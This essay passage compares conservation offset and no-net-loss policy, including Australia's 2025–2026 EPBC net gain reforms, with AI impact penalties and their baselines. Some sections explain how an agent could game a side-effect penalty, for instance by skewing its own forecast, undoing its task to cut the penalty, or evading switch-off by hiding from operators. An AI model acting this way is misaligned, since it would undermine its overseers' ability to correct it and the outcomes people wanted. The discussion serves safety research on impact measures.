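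The method is also noisy and slow. In levels with random growth, two records of an idle grid differ by roughly 10% of the average number of random cells. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of states, so reducing it to 1% would take 100,000 states. Wainwright and Eckersley use the method only to score agents after training. Training on it would teach an agent to pass the test instead of avoiding side effects in general, and would require a full simulation of the environment. In 2019 they called the choice of a baseline for training "very much an unsolved problem".

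A robot in an office would have to predict what would happen if it did nothing, based on incomplete observations of people who open doors, move chairs and change their minds. Wainwright and Eckersley suggest that an agent might learn its own approximate simulation. The agent, like the developer, would then supply the forecast that determines its own penalty.

### Whether an agent would bias its own baseline

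In SafeLife's scoring, a separate program computes the baseline and the agent can't alter it, so the agent has no equivalent of the developer's temptation to distort the baseline. Wainwright and Eckersley don't consider what would happen if the agent's own model did the forecasting. We can only infer the answer from how the penalty works, and no experiment has yet confirmed it in this setting.

The penalty is smallest when the forecast of the idle world resembles the world that the agent is about to create. In the earlier example with λ at 0.5, breaking the vase scored 8 and going round it scored 9. Now let q be the forecast probability that the vase would have broken anyway. If only losses count, the straight path scores:

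10 − 0.5 · 4 · (1 − q) = 8 + 2q

The agent breaks the vase whenever q exceeds 0.5. If every difference from the forecast counts, going round scores 9 − 2q, because leaving the vase intact differs from a forecast in which it breaks. The agent then breaks the vase whenever q exceeds 0.25. A pessimistic forecast about vases benefits the agent in the same way that a pessimistic forecast about forests benefits the mine.

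A developer knows what estimate it wants, but an AI agent that would gain from a false forecast wouldn't necessarily produce one. If a designer trains the forecasting model only to predict what happens next, training corrects errors whether or not they would benefit the agent. The risk is greater if the designer trains the whole system, including the forecasting model, to increase the reward minus the penalty. Training would then favour any change that lowers the penalty, and making the forecast less accurate might lower it more easily than improving the agent's behaviour.

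An agent that chooses among many plans can underestimate the deviation its chosen plan will cause, even when its forecasts are unbiased. Suppose it considers 100 plans that would each cause a deviation of 10, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 3. The plan with the lowest estimate will appear to cause a deviation of only about 2.5. The agent picks that plan because of the error, much as developers picked the rocky land because the average rate made it look better than it was.

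An agent could also make a pessimistic forecast true, as the owner does by creating a threat to a wood. With a stepwise inaction baseline, the agent's earlier actions can do this, as in the red-light example. The initial inaction baseline is not vulnerable to this manoeuvre.

The conservationists' remedies carry over fairly well. A designer can keep the forecasting model separate from the agent, train it only for accuracy, and cap the probability of breakage it can assign without evidence. The designer can also test the forecasts by leaving the robot switched off on randomly chosen days, the kind of trial Ferraro and Pattanayak wanted for conservation policies. After enough of these days, the designer would know how often vases break in that office when the robot is off, but not whether a particular vase would have survived a particular working day if the robot had been off.

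## When making up for harm should count

Both fields use the word "offsetting", but for different things. Conservation policy requires developers to make up for damage they can't avoid. A mining company with a biodiversity offset, for example, keeps its mine and improves nature elsewhere. An AI agent that offsets undoes its own effects, possibly including the result people wanted, and researchers treat this as a sign of a badly designed penalty.

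A developer meets its obligation by returning nature to the baseline, but an AI agent that returns to the baseline may have achieved nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes that research on side effects uses the baseline to measure and limit impact, not to judge performance.

### Putting the vase back

In the vase test from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. The initial inaction baseline assumes the agent never acts, so the vase soon breaks. After rescuing the vase, the agent can therefore lower its penalty by putting it back on the belt to break.

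Suppose that the vase would have broken at step 5, and that an intact vase counts as a deviation of 1 at each of the 15 steps after that. If the agent puts the vase back, it breaks two steps later than it would have without the agent. Ignoring the vase's position, the choices score:

Rescue the vase and keep it: 50 − 15λ

Rescue the vase and put it back: 50 − 2λ

Do nothing: 0

For any λ above zero, the agent scores higher by putting the vase back than by keeping it. When λ exceeds 25, the agent doesn't rescue the vase in the first place. So the vase breaks for every λ above zero, although an agent with no penalty would have saved it.

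The experiment gave much the same result. An agent without a penalty scored 0.98 out of 1. With the initial inaction baseline, relative reachability in its usual form, which counts delay as a loss, scored 0 because the agent took the vase off and then put it back. Every measure that counted changes in both directions also led to offsetting. Turner and colleagues compare the fault to building a car and immediately taking it apart. A developer would be doing the same by building a hospital, collecting the payment and then demolishing it to restore the field. The stepwise baseline prevented this offsetting.

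### Closing the door

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* describes a case in which people do want the agent to undo something it has done. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop. Unless it closes the door, the wind will knock over a vase inside the house.

Suppose reaching the shop is worth 50, closing the door takes time worth 1, and a broken vase counts once as an impact of 4. In the initial inaction baseline, the agent stays at home with the door shut and the vase whole. Leaving the door open scores 50 − 4λ and closing it scores 49, so the agent closes it if λ is above 0.25.

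Under the stepwise baseline with simulated futures, the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because the simulation predicts the breakage. Closing the door afterward does not reduce that penalty. Leaving the door open scores 50 − 4λ, and closing it scores 49 − 4λ, or 49 − 8λ if every change counts. No value of λ makes closing the door worthwhile, for the same reason that the driver in the red-light example doesn't brake.

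| Baseline | Vase on the belt | Open door |
|---|---|---|
| Initial inaction | Puts the vase back to break | Closes the door |
| Stepwise inaction | Keeps the vase | Leaves the door open |
| Starting state | Keeps the vase | Closes the door |

Using the starting state as the baseline gives the right answer in both cases, but only because someone wanted both vases to stay as they were. The same baseline would also make the agent take the customer's sushi.

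Researchers have disagreed about which of the other two faults is worse. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues recommended the initial inaction baseline because of cases like the door. In 2025, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* used the stepwise baseline, partly because that baseline doesn't penalize an agent repeatedly for a single action.

### Effects that belong to the task

In her 2020 post as Vika, Krakovna separates the two cases by whether the effect is part of the objective. The agent takes the vase off the belt to keep it intact, so it should not undo that effect. It opens the door only to get to the shop. The door's other effects, such as letting strangers into the house, are not part of the objective, and the agent should undo them if it can. The stepwise baseline can't separate the cases because it removes the incentive for both kinds of undoing.

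Krakovna would return to the initial inaction baseline and use the task reward to stop the agent from undoing the task's effects. The designer would reward the agent in every state where the vase is intact, rather than once for the rescue. In the earlier example, the agent receives a penalty of λ at each step while the vase is intact, so any reward above λ per step makes it keep the vase. She argues that this is a reasonable demand on designers, because they should be able to say what they want the agent to achieve, even though they can't list everything it should leave alone.

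Lindner and colleagues trace the fault to the same gap in the reward. Designers usually reward a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase being off the belt, and leave out the consequences that made the task worth doing. But they have three objections to paying for every completed state:

- The payment may be large enough to make the agent ignore harm. If it earns 10 per step while the vase is off the belt, it will leave the vase blocking a fire exit unless the penalty for that exceeds 10 per step.
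- Many tasks have no finished state. An agent that runs a power station earns its reward bit by bit.
- An agent that goes on earning after it has finished has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

Krakovna's other fix restarts the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. After the agent rescues the vase, the baseline becomes a world in which the agent does nothing from then on. The vase stays off the belt in that world, so putting it back would now count as a deviation. On the way to the shop, the agent hasn't yet earned a reward, so the baseline is still the house with its door shut, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

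She notes that this works only if rewards are rare and the designer gives none for partial progress. A robot rewarded for every crumb it picked up would restart its baseline so often that it would behave almost as if its baseline were stepwise. The designer also has to simulate the future at each restart. Otherwise, if the agent reached the shop before the wind reached the vase, the new baseline would include the breakage, which would then not count against the agent.

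Lindner and colleagues suggest drawing a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which. Everything that follows from the goal state would count as a consequence of the task, and the agent would have no incentive to undo it, though it could still undo other effects. They haven't extended this to tasks without a goal state. Even with a goal state, the rule could protect effects people don't want, because the graph doesn't distinguish them from the ones people do want. If the task is to light a fire in a hearth, the fire causes both warmth and smoke, so the rule would also discourage the agent from opening a window to let the smoke out.

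### Losses that nobody can undo

In Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 experiments, the agent kept the rescued vase intact under the initial inaction baseline, without any change to the reward, when the penalty was relative reachability counting only losses and γ was 1, so that delay didn't matter. The agent could still put the vase back and let it break, so it had lost no options and had nothing to offset. With γ at 0.99, the broken vase was a few steps further away, which counted as a slight loss. The agent wasn't penalized for moving in this test, so even this slight penalty made it put the vase back.

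An agent using this combination should also close the door, though the experiments didn't include that case. If the wind breaks the vase, the agent can never again reach a state in which the vase is whole. It has lost nothing while it can still shut the door, so it has a reason to shut it before the vase breaks.

However, the measure does not penalize damage that the agent could repair but doesn't. A robot could pile all the furniture in the hall and leave it there without a penalty. This is like a regulator recording no loss at a mine because the company could still restore the site. The same combination also failed the off-switch test.

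### When a gain cancels a loss

No net loss lets gains cancel losses. The two AI measures don't, because relative reachability counts only losses and attainable utility preservation counts every change, whether gain or loss. In the next table, a developer destroys a wetland worth 10 units and may then do something to make up for it. Each figure is the final shortfall or penalty relative to a world in which the developer did nothing. For simplicity, the wetland and the wood stand in for the states or goals that the AI measures use.

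| What the developer does | Net | Losses only | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys the wetland | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Also improves a wood by 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Also improves a wood by 15 | −5 | 10 | 25 |
| Restores the same wetland in full | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With net accounting, improving the wood makes up for the harm to the wetland or even leaves a net gain. If only losses count, the developer has no reason to improve the wood, and if gains and losses both count as impact, it has a reason not to. But all three methods give full credit for restoring the wetland. The AI measures are stricter about equivalence than most offset policies, because they never let a gain in one thing make up for a loss in another.

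Turner and colleagues counted gains as well as losses so that designers could correct an agent. An agent that avoids being switched off can pursue more goals than one that is off, so if only losses counted, it could hide in the factory from the people trying to stop it and incur no penalty. A larger wetland gives a developer no comparable power over the regulator, so conservationists have little reason to fear gains.

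But penalizing every gain also discourages useful ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system running a chemical plant that finds a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing its work. People would want the system to capture it, but a penalty on all impact would discourage that. A losses-only penalty would permit the capture but give the system no reason to do it.

Some AI impact measures let gains cancel losses. Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its future surroundings. Krakovna and colleagues considered penalizing a drop in empowerment and found that this would miss some damage. An agent could destroy one object and gain another that gave it just as much control, leaving its empowerment unchanged. A habitat score has the same weakness when a common grassland can make up for a rare one.

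Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant also shows the problem with too crude a unit. The penalty depends on the mass of waste, so the system chooses a reaction that makes a small amount of poison over one that makes a larger amount of oxygen. Raising λ doesn't correct this, and a high enough λ shuts the plant down.

In one respect, an impact penalty is closer to a tax on damage than to an offset. The agent may break something if the task is valuable enough, and nobody has to repair it. By contrast, a mining company's profit, however large, does not count towards no net loss. Maron and colleagues consider replacing offsets with simple environmental taxes in their 2025 review. These might deter damage and pay for conservation more efficiently, but they warn that irreplaceable ecosystems could be lost in exchange for easily replaced ones.

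### What an offset can't replace

Conservationists accept compensation only within limits. IUCN requires exchange rules that set which kinds of gain can offset which kinds of damage, so that gains stay equivalent to losses. This equivalence is hard to check. At the Madagascan mine, researchers could evaluate the outcome for the forest but not for the many species, often found nowhere else, that the mine's biodiversity plan covered. A company that buys timber or metals often can't tell where its suppliers did damage or what they destroyed. Maron and colleagues say that buying biodiversity credits for such unknown losses isn't strictly offsetting, because nobody could know the net outcome.

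IUCN's *The nature-positive goal and the mitigation hierarchy* (2025) opposes projects that would damage something irreplaceable. Maron and colleagues add that if nobody knows how to help a rare species recover, the developer can't promise to replace what it destroys, so it has to avoid the damage.

Replacements also take time, as the simulated grassland near Melbourne showed. Suppose a developer clears 100 units of woodland and plants a replacement that grows steadily to 100 units over 30 years. In that time, the region loses the equivalent of 1,500 units for one year. Planting a third more would make up for this by year 60. But a bird that nests only in old trees can't wait 30 years for one, however many saplings the developer plants. Maron and colleagues report criticism that current multipliers may be too small to cover delays and uncertainty. They recommend larger multipliers and the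 use of already verified gains, which a well-run wetland bank can sell.

To make a gain permanent, owners can accept a legal restriction on the land, and a trust fund can pay for its upkeep. Maron and colleagues find that such arrangements are not always in place.

Even a sound offset could do harm if it made developers less willing to avoid damage, and the evidence on whether this happens is mixed. In parts of Australia and North America, offsetting quickly became more common than avoidance. Offsets also appear to give developers more room to negotiate over projects that planners would once have rejected. But when developers used software that showed the offset cost of each layout, their final plans did substantially less damage than their first ones. Studies in New South Wales and Florida found no link between introducing offset policies and the rate of deforestation or development approvals.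 The price of offsets probably matters a great deal, since cheap offsets give developers little reason to change their plans.

### What an AI penalty could borrow

The suggestions below are new and untested. They start from a rule that works like the deposit a mining company gets back after restoring its site. The rule would penalize the agent for each loss when its action causes it, as the stepwise baseline does. If the agent later repaired the same thing, it would recover the penalty but never more than that, so it couldn't gain by breaking things in order to mend them.

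If λ is 1 and only losses count, leaving the door open scores 50 − 4 = 46. Closing it scores 50 − 4 + 4 − 1 = 49, so the agent closes it. In the conveyor belt case, rescuing the vase causes no loss, so there is nothing to refund and keeping it scores 50. Putting it back would break it and score 46. The refund would also give the driver a reason to brake at the red light.

The designer must still specify which effects belong to the task. If an agent has to carry a box to another room and the measure counts delay, the box's absence from the first room is a small loss. The agent would then earn a refund for carrying the box back after collecting its reward. To prevent this, the designer would have to exclude the box's position from the refund or keep rewarding the agent while the box was in the right place. The measure also wouldn't penalize an agent for increasing its own power, so the off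 switch would need a separate safeguard.

Equivalence is the easiest limit to borrow, and some tools for language-model agents already have a version of it. *POLAR* gives more credit to an action that reverses another than to one that merely compensates for it, because it subtracts a weight for what is lost from the compensating action's credit. If full credit is 1 and the weight is 0.2, the compensating action gets 0.8. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that extend themselves, distinguishes between restoring an agent's own state and reversing its effect on the world. Its undo function can restore the agent's state but can't retract what others have already seen. An agent that sent a confidential email should therefore get no credit for deleting its own copy.

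Designers could require the agent to stop and ask before harming anything irreplaceable, no matter how much compensation it could provide. Waghmare and Sufi's default settings ask for approval before tool calls in three of their five reversibility classes. They also warn against using reversibility as a substitute for severity. A crushed paper cup may be beyond repair without mattering to anyone, so someone would still have to choose which things the rule covers.

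The refund could shrink the longer the damage lasts. Without some penalty for delay, the agent could leave the repair until the end of its task, even if people needed the damaged item in the meantime. If the refund fell by 1% per step, an agent that took 50 steps to repair a loss of 4 would get back about 2.4. But the rate would be a guess, and Maron and colleagues' review lists arbitrary discounting among the common criticisms of offset accounting.

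Permanence would be the hardest limit to enforce. The designer could simulate what happens after the repair, or hold back the refund until the repair has lasted some time. Turner and colleagues' planning agents looked nine steps ahead, which would be far too few to detect that a glued vase falls apart after a week.

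## Who answers for losses no single actor caused

Nature in a region can still decline even if every developer makes up for everything it clears. In the earlier example, three developers each replaced all the habitat they destroyed, but unregulated losses still took the region from 1,000 units to 800. If the government has promised no net loss for the whole region, somebody has to supply the missing 200 units, but none of the three developers is required to.

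### Two promises with one name

Maron and colleagues (2018) call the promise about the region an overarching goal and the developer's duty an impact-specific one. British Columbia, for example, adopted an overarching goal of no net reduction in forest land from its 2015 area, though the law was not yet in force when they wrote.

They accept a declining trend as the reference point for the developer's duty, at least at first, but want the overarching goal measured against a desired state.

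Existing policies mostly follow this pattern. All five overarching policies in the paper state a current or desired condition as their reference point, while six of the eleven impact-specific ones use a trend that is, or may be, a decline. Australia had both kinds at once. Its Native Vegetation Framework aimed to increase the extent of native vegetation, but its offset policies assumed it was disappearing. The offsets therefore could not have achieved the framework's goal, even if every developer had complied.

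### How the cost moves to the public

Suppose a developer clears a wood worth 100 units that would have lost one unit a year anyway. Measured against that declining baseline, the replacement has to be worth 90 units after ten years and 50 after fifty. A government that has promised to keep all 100 must supply the difference, which is 10 units after ten years and 50 after fifty. Maron and colleagues describe this as a progressive shift of cost onto society from those responsible for the damage.

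The shift isn't always unfair. The wood would have lost those 50 units without the developer, and Maron and colleagues think it reasonable to spend public money on losses that no offset rule covers. They object to keeping the same baseline after the public has started paying. Once public spending slows the decline, regulators have to account for the slower decline in what they require of developers.

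For example, in the region with the mine, the developer clears 100 units, and its protection prevents 60% of the background loss, in addition to whatever it restores. Suppose the government then pays for weed control and fire management that cut the background loss over the decade from 100 units to 50.

| Case | Background loss before protection | Averted by developer | Restored by developer | Units in 2030 |
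|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public spending | 100 | 60 | 40 | 900 |
| Public spending, updated baseline | 50 | 30 | 70 | 950 |
| Public spending, old baseline | 50 | 30 | 40 | 920 |

With the old baseline, the regulator still credits the developer with averting 60 units of loss, although only 30 are now left to avert. The public has paid to save 50 units, but the region ends up only 20 units better off because the other 30 make up for part of the mine's damage.

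### Wider duties, public money and levies

One way to close the gap is to require more people to offset the damage they do, as in the earlier case of extending the policy to grazing. But Maron and colleagues warn that transaction costs are high when many small losses each need a separate offset.

England's government has extended its 10% requirement to major infrastructure, but it also exempted developments smaller than 0.2 hectares from 6 August 2026, unless they harm priority habitat on the site (Thomson Snell & Passmore, *BNG Update*, 2026). It wanted to reduce the burden on small developers and local authorities. The same regulations ended an exemption for people building their own homes. Fifty exempt sites of 0.19 hectares would cover 9.5 hectares without anyone owing a gain, whereas a single development of that size would normally owe the full 10%. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which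 advises the government, complained that the government's impact assessment gave no reason for the changed balance between environmental and business interests.

Sometimes no one can be charged for a loss. The people who brought in a weed may have died a century ago, and no single emitter caused the drought that dried out a marsh. Public money can pay for such losses, and Maron and colleagues think it may also be a cheaper way to reach a national goal than requiring an offset for every small clearing. But a later government can cut the budget, while an offset duty applies for as long as the law does.

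They also suggest green taxes based on a simple measure of damage, such as the area cleared, with rates that vary with local biodiversity. If a government needed 6 million dollars a year to make up for background losses and landholders cleared 2,000 hectares a year, an average levy of 3,000 dollars a hectare would raise it. Nobody would have to find a matching offset for each field. But if the levy halved clearing, revenue would also halve, while background losses, such as those from spreading weeds, would continue.

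### Australia's net gain test

Australia settled some of these questions in law on 28 November 2025, when its parliament passed a reform of the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation (EPBC) Act 1999, which covers threatened species, internationally important wetlands and other "protected matters". The reform introduced a net gain test, described in Mondaq's *A Comprehensive Guide To The New Reforms*. A project that would cause significant damage the developer can't avoid, mitigate or repair must pass this test before the minister may approve it. The Act also defines "unacceptable" impacts, which a developer can't offset.

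The old offset policy aimed to "improve or maintain" the viability of protected species and places, compared with what would have happened without the development. A required net gain sounds more ambitious. The governing Australian Labor Party says in *First National Environmental Standards set amid ongoing EPBC reform* that this requirement ensures offsets "more than compensate" for damage that developers can't avoid or repair.

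The Act leaves much of the detail to National Environmental Standards, which are binding rules that the minister makes. The standard for offsets went through two drafts, and its wording and the criticisms of it changed, so it matters which version a critic was addressing.

The first draft, the *National Environmental Standard (Environmental Offsets) 2025* (2025), was open for comment from 10 November 2025 to 30 January 2026, according to *Environmental Offsets Standard*, a consultation page from the federal environment department (DCCEEW). The draft defined a measurable improvement as an increase in condition relative to "a current baseline", which pointed to the site's present state. The policy paper published with it used a counterfactual baseline, described as what would occur without the offset activity, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright reported.

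The Biodiversity Council, an Australian expert group, criticised this first draft for defining offsets in terms of "a gain" instead of a net gain. It thought the policy paper's definitions of net gain and baseline were suitable and wanted them in the legal text. In April 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended another round of consultation on a revised draft and the proposed parts of any offsets calculator (Parliament of Australia's *Environment Protection Reform Bill 2025 and six related bills* (2026)).

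The revised draft, released in May, still had no clear definition. The Australian Academy of Science (2026) objected that without one, no one can determine whether an offset has made up for the harm. The new policy paper did contain a working definition, but the academy pointed out that definitions in a policy paper carry no legal weight. The Environmental Defenders Office, a community legal centre, similarly complained in its *Submission Guide* (2026) that the draft still left unclear what developers had to deliver under the phrase "the required net gain".

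### Two sites, two baselines

The final standard, which took effect on 21 August 2026, separates two comparisons that the drafts had confused. Shea, Rafie and colleagues (2026), in *New National Environmental Standards for Offsets, Community Engagement and Data*, explain that the net gain is what a developer must achieve compared with the baseline of the site it damages (the impact site). A measurable improvement is what an offset achieves compared with the baseline of the offset site. The developer may add up improvements from several offsets, and the total must at least equal the required net gain.

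Suppose a mine destroys habitat worth 100 units and officials require 110 in return. Three offset sites that improve by 50, 40 and 20 units would together be enough. The 110 is invented for this example. EDO's *First four EPBC Standards have been made* (2026), written after the government had finalised the standards, says that net gain still has no meaningful definition and that its interpretation is entirely up to the decision-maker. EDO called the standards a missed opportunity. Regulations can still fill the gap, and the first policy paper said they would include information on how developers could demonstrate a net gain.

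Whether a developer can still claim averted losses depends on what counts as the offset site's baseline. Shea and colleagues note that the relevant time for assessing a baseline can vary by type of offset, which suggests that officials measure the site's state at a particular date. On that reading, protecting a healthy wood earns no credit, because the wood doesn't improve. If the baseline is a forecast of decline, protecting the wood earns credit, as it did under the old policy. The NESP Threatened Species Recovery Hub (2017) wrote guidance on averted loss for that policy.

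Under the new standard's separate principle of additionality, an offset should deliver a benefit beyond what would otherwise have occurred, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *EPBC Act*. This test is counterfactual, but it doesn't specify which baseline officials should use to calculate an improvement. Neither law firm mentions a ban on averted-loss credits or a rule for calculating them, so it's unclear how the standard treats them.

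If the baseline is a measured state, the two tests together would be stricter than either alone. The farmer's abandoned field, which would grow from 10 units to 15 without help, improves on its measured state but fails the additionality test. The protected wood passes the additionality test if someone would otherwise have cleared it, but it does not improve. Only land that improves because of the offset would pass both.

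Even then, the region would decline. As in the earlier examples, gains of 110 units would leave it with 910 in 2030, whether the developer restored all 110 or averted the loss of 60 and restored 50. But the developer's choice affects what the government can do next. If protection can avert the loss of 60 units at most and the developer only restores habitat, the government can still protect land and raise the total to 970. If the developer has already averted the loss of those 60 units, the government would have to restore 60 to reach the same total, which is usually slower and less certain than protection.

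### The goal that no developer has to meet

A companion standard in the Australian reform also sets the overarching goal that each protected matter is protected, conserved, restored and recovered. During the first consultation, a prominent concern was how an individual developer could show that its project was consistent with such broad aims. The government responded by requiring consistency only with the detailed principles, "having regard to the objectives and outcomes", a change that Shea and colleagues trace through the drafts.

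It is hard to see how a government could do otherwise for a single project, since one mine can't bring a species back. But this leaves no one obliged to meet the objective. EDO reports that the companion standard defines protecting a species or place as limiting the damage and having the developer appropriately compensate for any that remains. Under that definition, a plant could be protected from every regulated project and still be wiped out by weeds.

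The reform does give more people duties. The Act's long-standing broad exemption for forestry under regional agreements with the states is ending, and new operations that start after mid-2027 will have to comply with the Act's main protections. EDO also lists new land-clearing requirements covering the Great Barrier Reef catchment and vegetation that has regrown for at least 15 years. The wider scope has drawn political criticism. On 1 December 2026, when the new approval laws took effect, the Nationals' leader Matt Canavan warned that farmers faced confusing and unfair guidelines (Beef Central's *Warning as EPBC laws come into effect today* (2026)).

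Small losses remain a problem, because the net gain test applies only to significant ones. Planning for a whole region may help, and the reformed Act introduces binding bioregional plans. Mondaq's *EPBC Act Reforms* describes proposed regulations that would require each plan to identify where protected matters are, specify the remaining damage it would address and include monitoring. A regulator with such a plan could notice that a hundred minor clearings were dividing up the same habitat. The plan would determine whether the regulator could make anyone compensate for the loss.

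A small group of developers might also do more than the law requires. QCC's *Enhanced Environmental Outcomes Framework* (2026), for example, offers large renewable energy projects guidance on delivering measurable gains. A voluntary framework can encourage a wind farm's developer to contribute more, but a government can't be sure that the contributions will match the shortfall.

### Paying instead of restoring

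A developer in Australia can also pass the net gain test by paying a restoration contribution charge, where one is available for the species or place concerned. A new official, the Restoration Contribution Holder, then spends the money. The environment department (DCCEEW) supports this option because offsets can be complex to deliver and don't always achieve results at the scale of a landscape, and because payments should reduce delay and uncertainty for developers, according to its *Restoration Contributions Calculator methodology*.

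This argument has some merit. Ten developers who each fence off a small wood may achieve less than one programme that removes foxes from the whole district. A pooled fund could address background causes that no single offset could.

The payment also shifts the risk of a shortfall away from the developer. If a proper offset would cost 12 million dollars and the charge is 8 million, the developer has met its obligation, and either the public pays the other 4 million or the species doesn't get a proper offset. When the reform was still a bill, The Australia Institute's *Payments to destroy and lessons not learned* (2025) warned that a project could go ahead with no guarantee that the fund would ever find an equivalent offset. It also objected that the fund could spend the money on actions that didn't benefit the species the project had harmed.

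The principles for offsets might have limited that risk, but the policy paper for the second draft indicated that the fund's decisions would not have to follow them, as the Conservation Council (2026) complained at the time. After the standard became final, EDO considered it unclear whether the principles would apply to those decisions and was still arguing that they should. A developer that restores land itself must therefore satisfy eight principles, but if it pays into the fund instead, the official responsible for the result may not be bound by any of them.

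### Many agents with a low impact each

A similar gap could arise among AI agents. The experiments with vases, sushi and green cells tested penalties on only one agent at a time, so what follows is an inference from the formulas.

Let W be the actual state of the world, W₋ᵢ the state if agent i alone had done nothing, and W₀ the state if none of the agents had acted. Each agent's penalty depends on d(W, W₋ᵢ), while their combined impact is d(W, W₀). The individual values of d(W, W₋ᵢ) need not add up to d(W, W₀).

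Suppose a pond has 100 reeds, and its fish die if fewer than 50 remain. Several robots each cut one reed. The table shows only the effect on the fish, with their death counted as a deviation of 1.

| Robots that cut a reed | Fish | Each robot's impact | Sum of the robots' impacts | Combined impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Survive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 51 | Die | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| 60 | Die | 0 | 0 | 1 |

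With 51 robots, the fish would have survived if any one of them had stayed idle, so each bears the full penalty. With 60, the fish would have died even if one had stayed idle, so no robot has any impact on them, and a designer who checked the robots one by one would find nothing wrong. If each robot instead assumed that the others were switched off, like the two AIs that aimed the laser at the asteroid, it would compare one missing reed with none and also find no impact on the fish.

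The designer could compare the world with W₀ and penalize every robot for the combined impact. But with 60 robots, one that leaves its reed uncut still receives the penalty, because the other 59 cut theirs and kill the fish. It could escape the penalty by stopping enough of the others, so this design would restore the motive to interfere that inaction baselines were meant to remove.

Whoever runs the robots could avoid this by limiting the total. The operator could set the limit at 50 reeds and give out 50 permits, and each robot would answer only for keeping to its permit. Fisheries managers do much the same with catch quotas. However, the operator would have to know the threshold, and robots from several companies would need a common authority.

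### When stopping a decline counts as interference

A limit of this kind can keep many agents from causing a decline together, but it does nothing about a decline that none of them caused. This is the main limitation of the comparison between nature goals and impact penalties.

In the region that loses 10 units a year, one agent might stop the decline completely by controlling weeds and fires throughout the decade, so that the region still has 1,000 units in 2030. Another might clear 100 units at the start and then do nothing, which would leave 800. If either agent had done nothing throughout, the region would have had 900. An initial inaction baseline that counts every change therefore gives both agents a deviation of 100 in 2030. A government with a goal of no net loss since 2020 would call the first result a success and the second a loss of 200 units.

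Counting only losses removes the first agent's penalty but gives it no reason to start work. A starting-state baseline gives it a reason, but would also lead it to take the customer's sushi. The designer can't fix this by choosing a better inaction baseline, because inaction baselines are meant to keep the agent from preventing changes it didn't cause, such as the spread of weeds.

A designer who wants an agent to halt a decline therefore has to make that its task and reward it for the habitat it saves. The penalty can then discourage side effects, such as poisoning the river while killing weeds. A nature goal instead starts with the outcome the government wants for the whole region. Offset rules for individual developers achieve only part of that outcome, and the rest is a public duty even when nobody did anything wrong.
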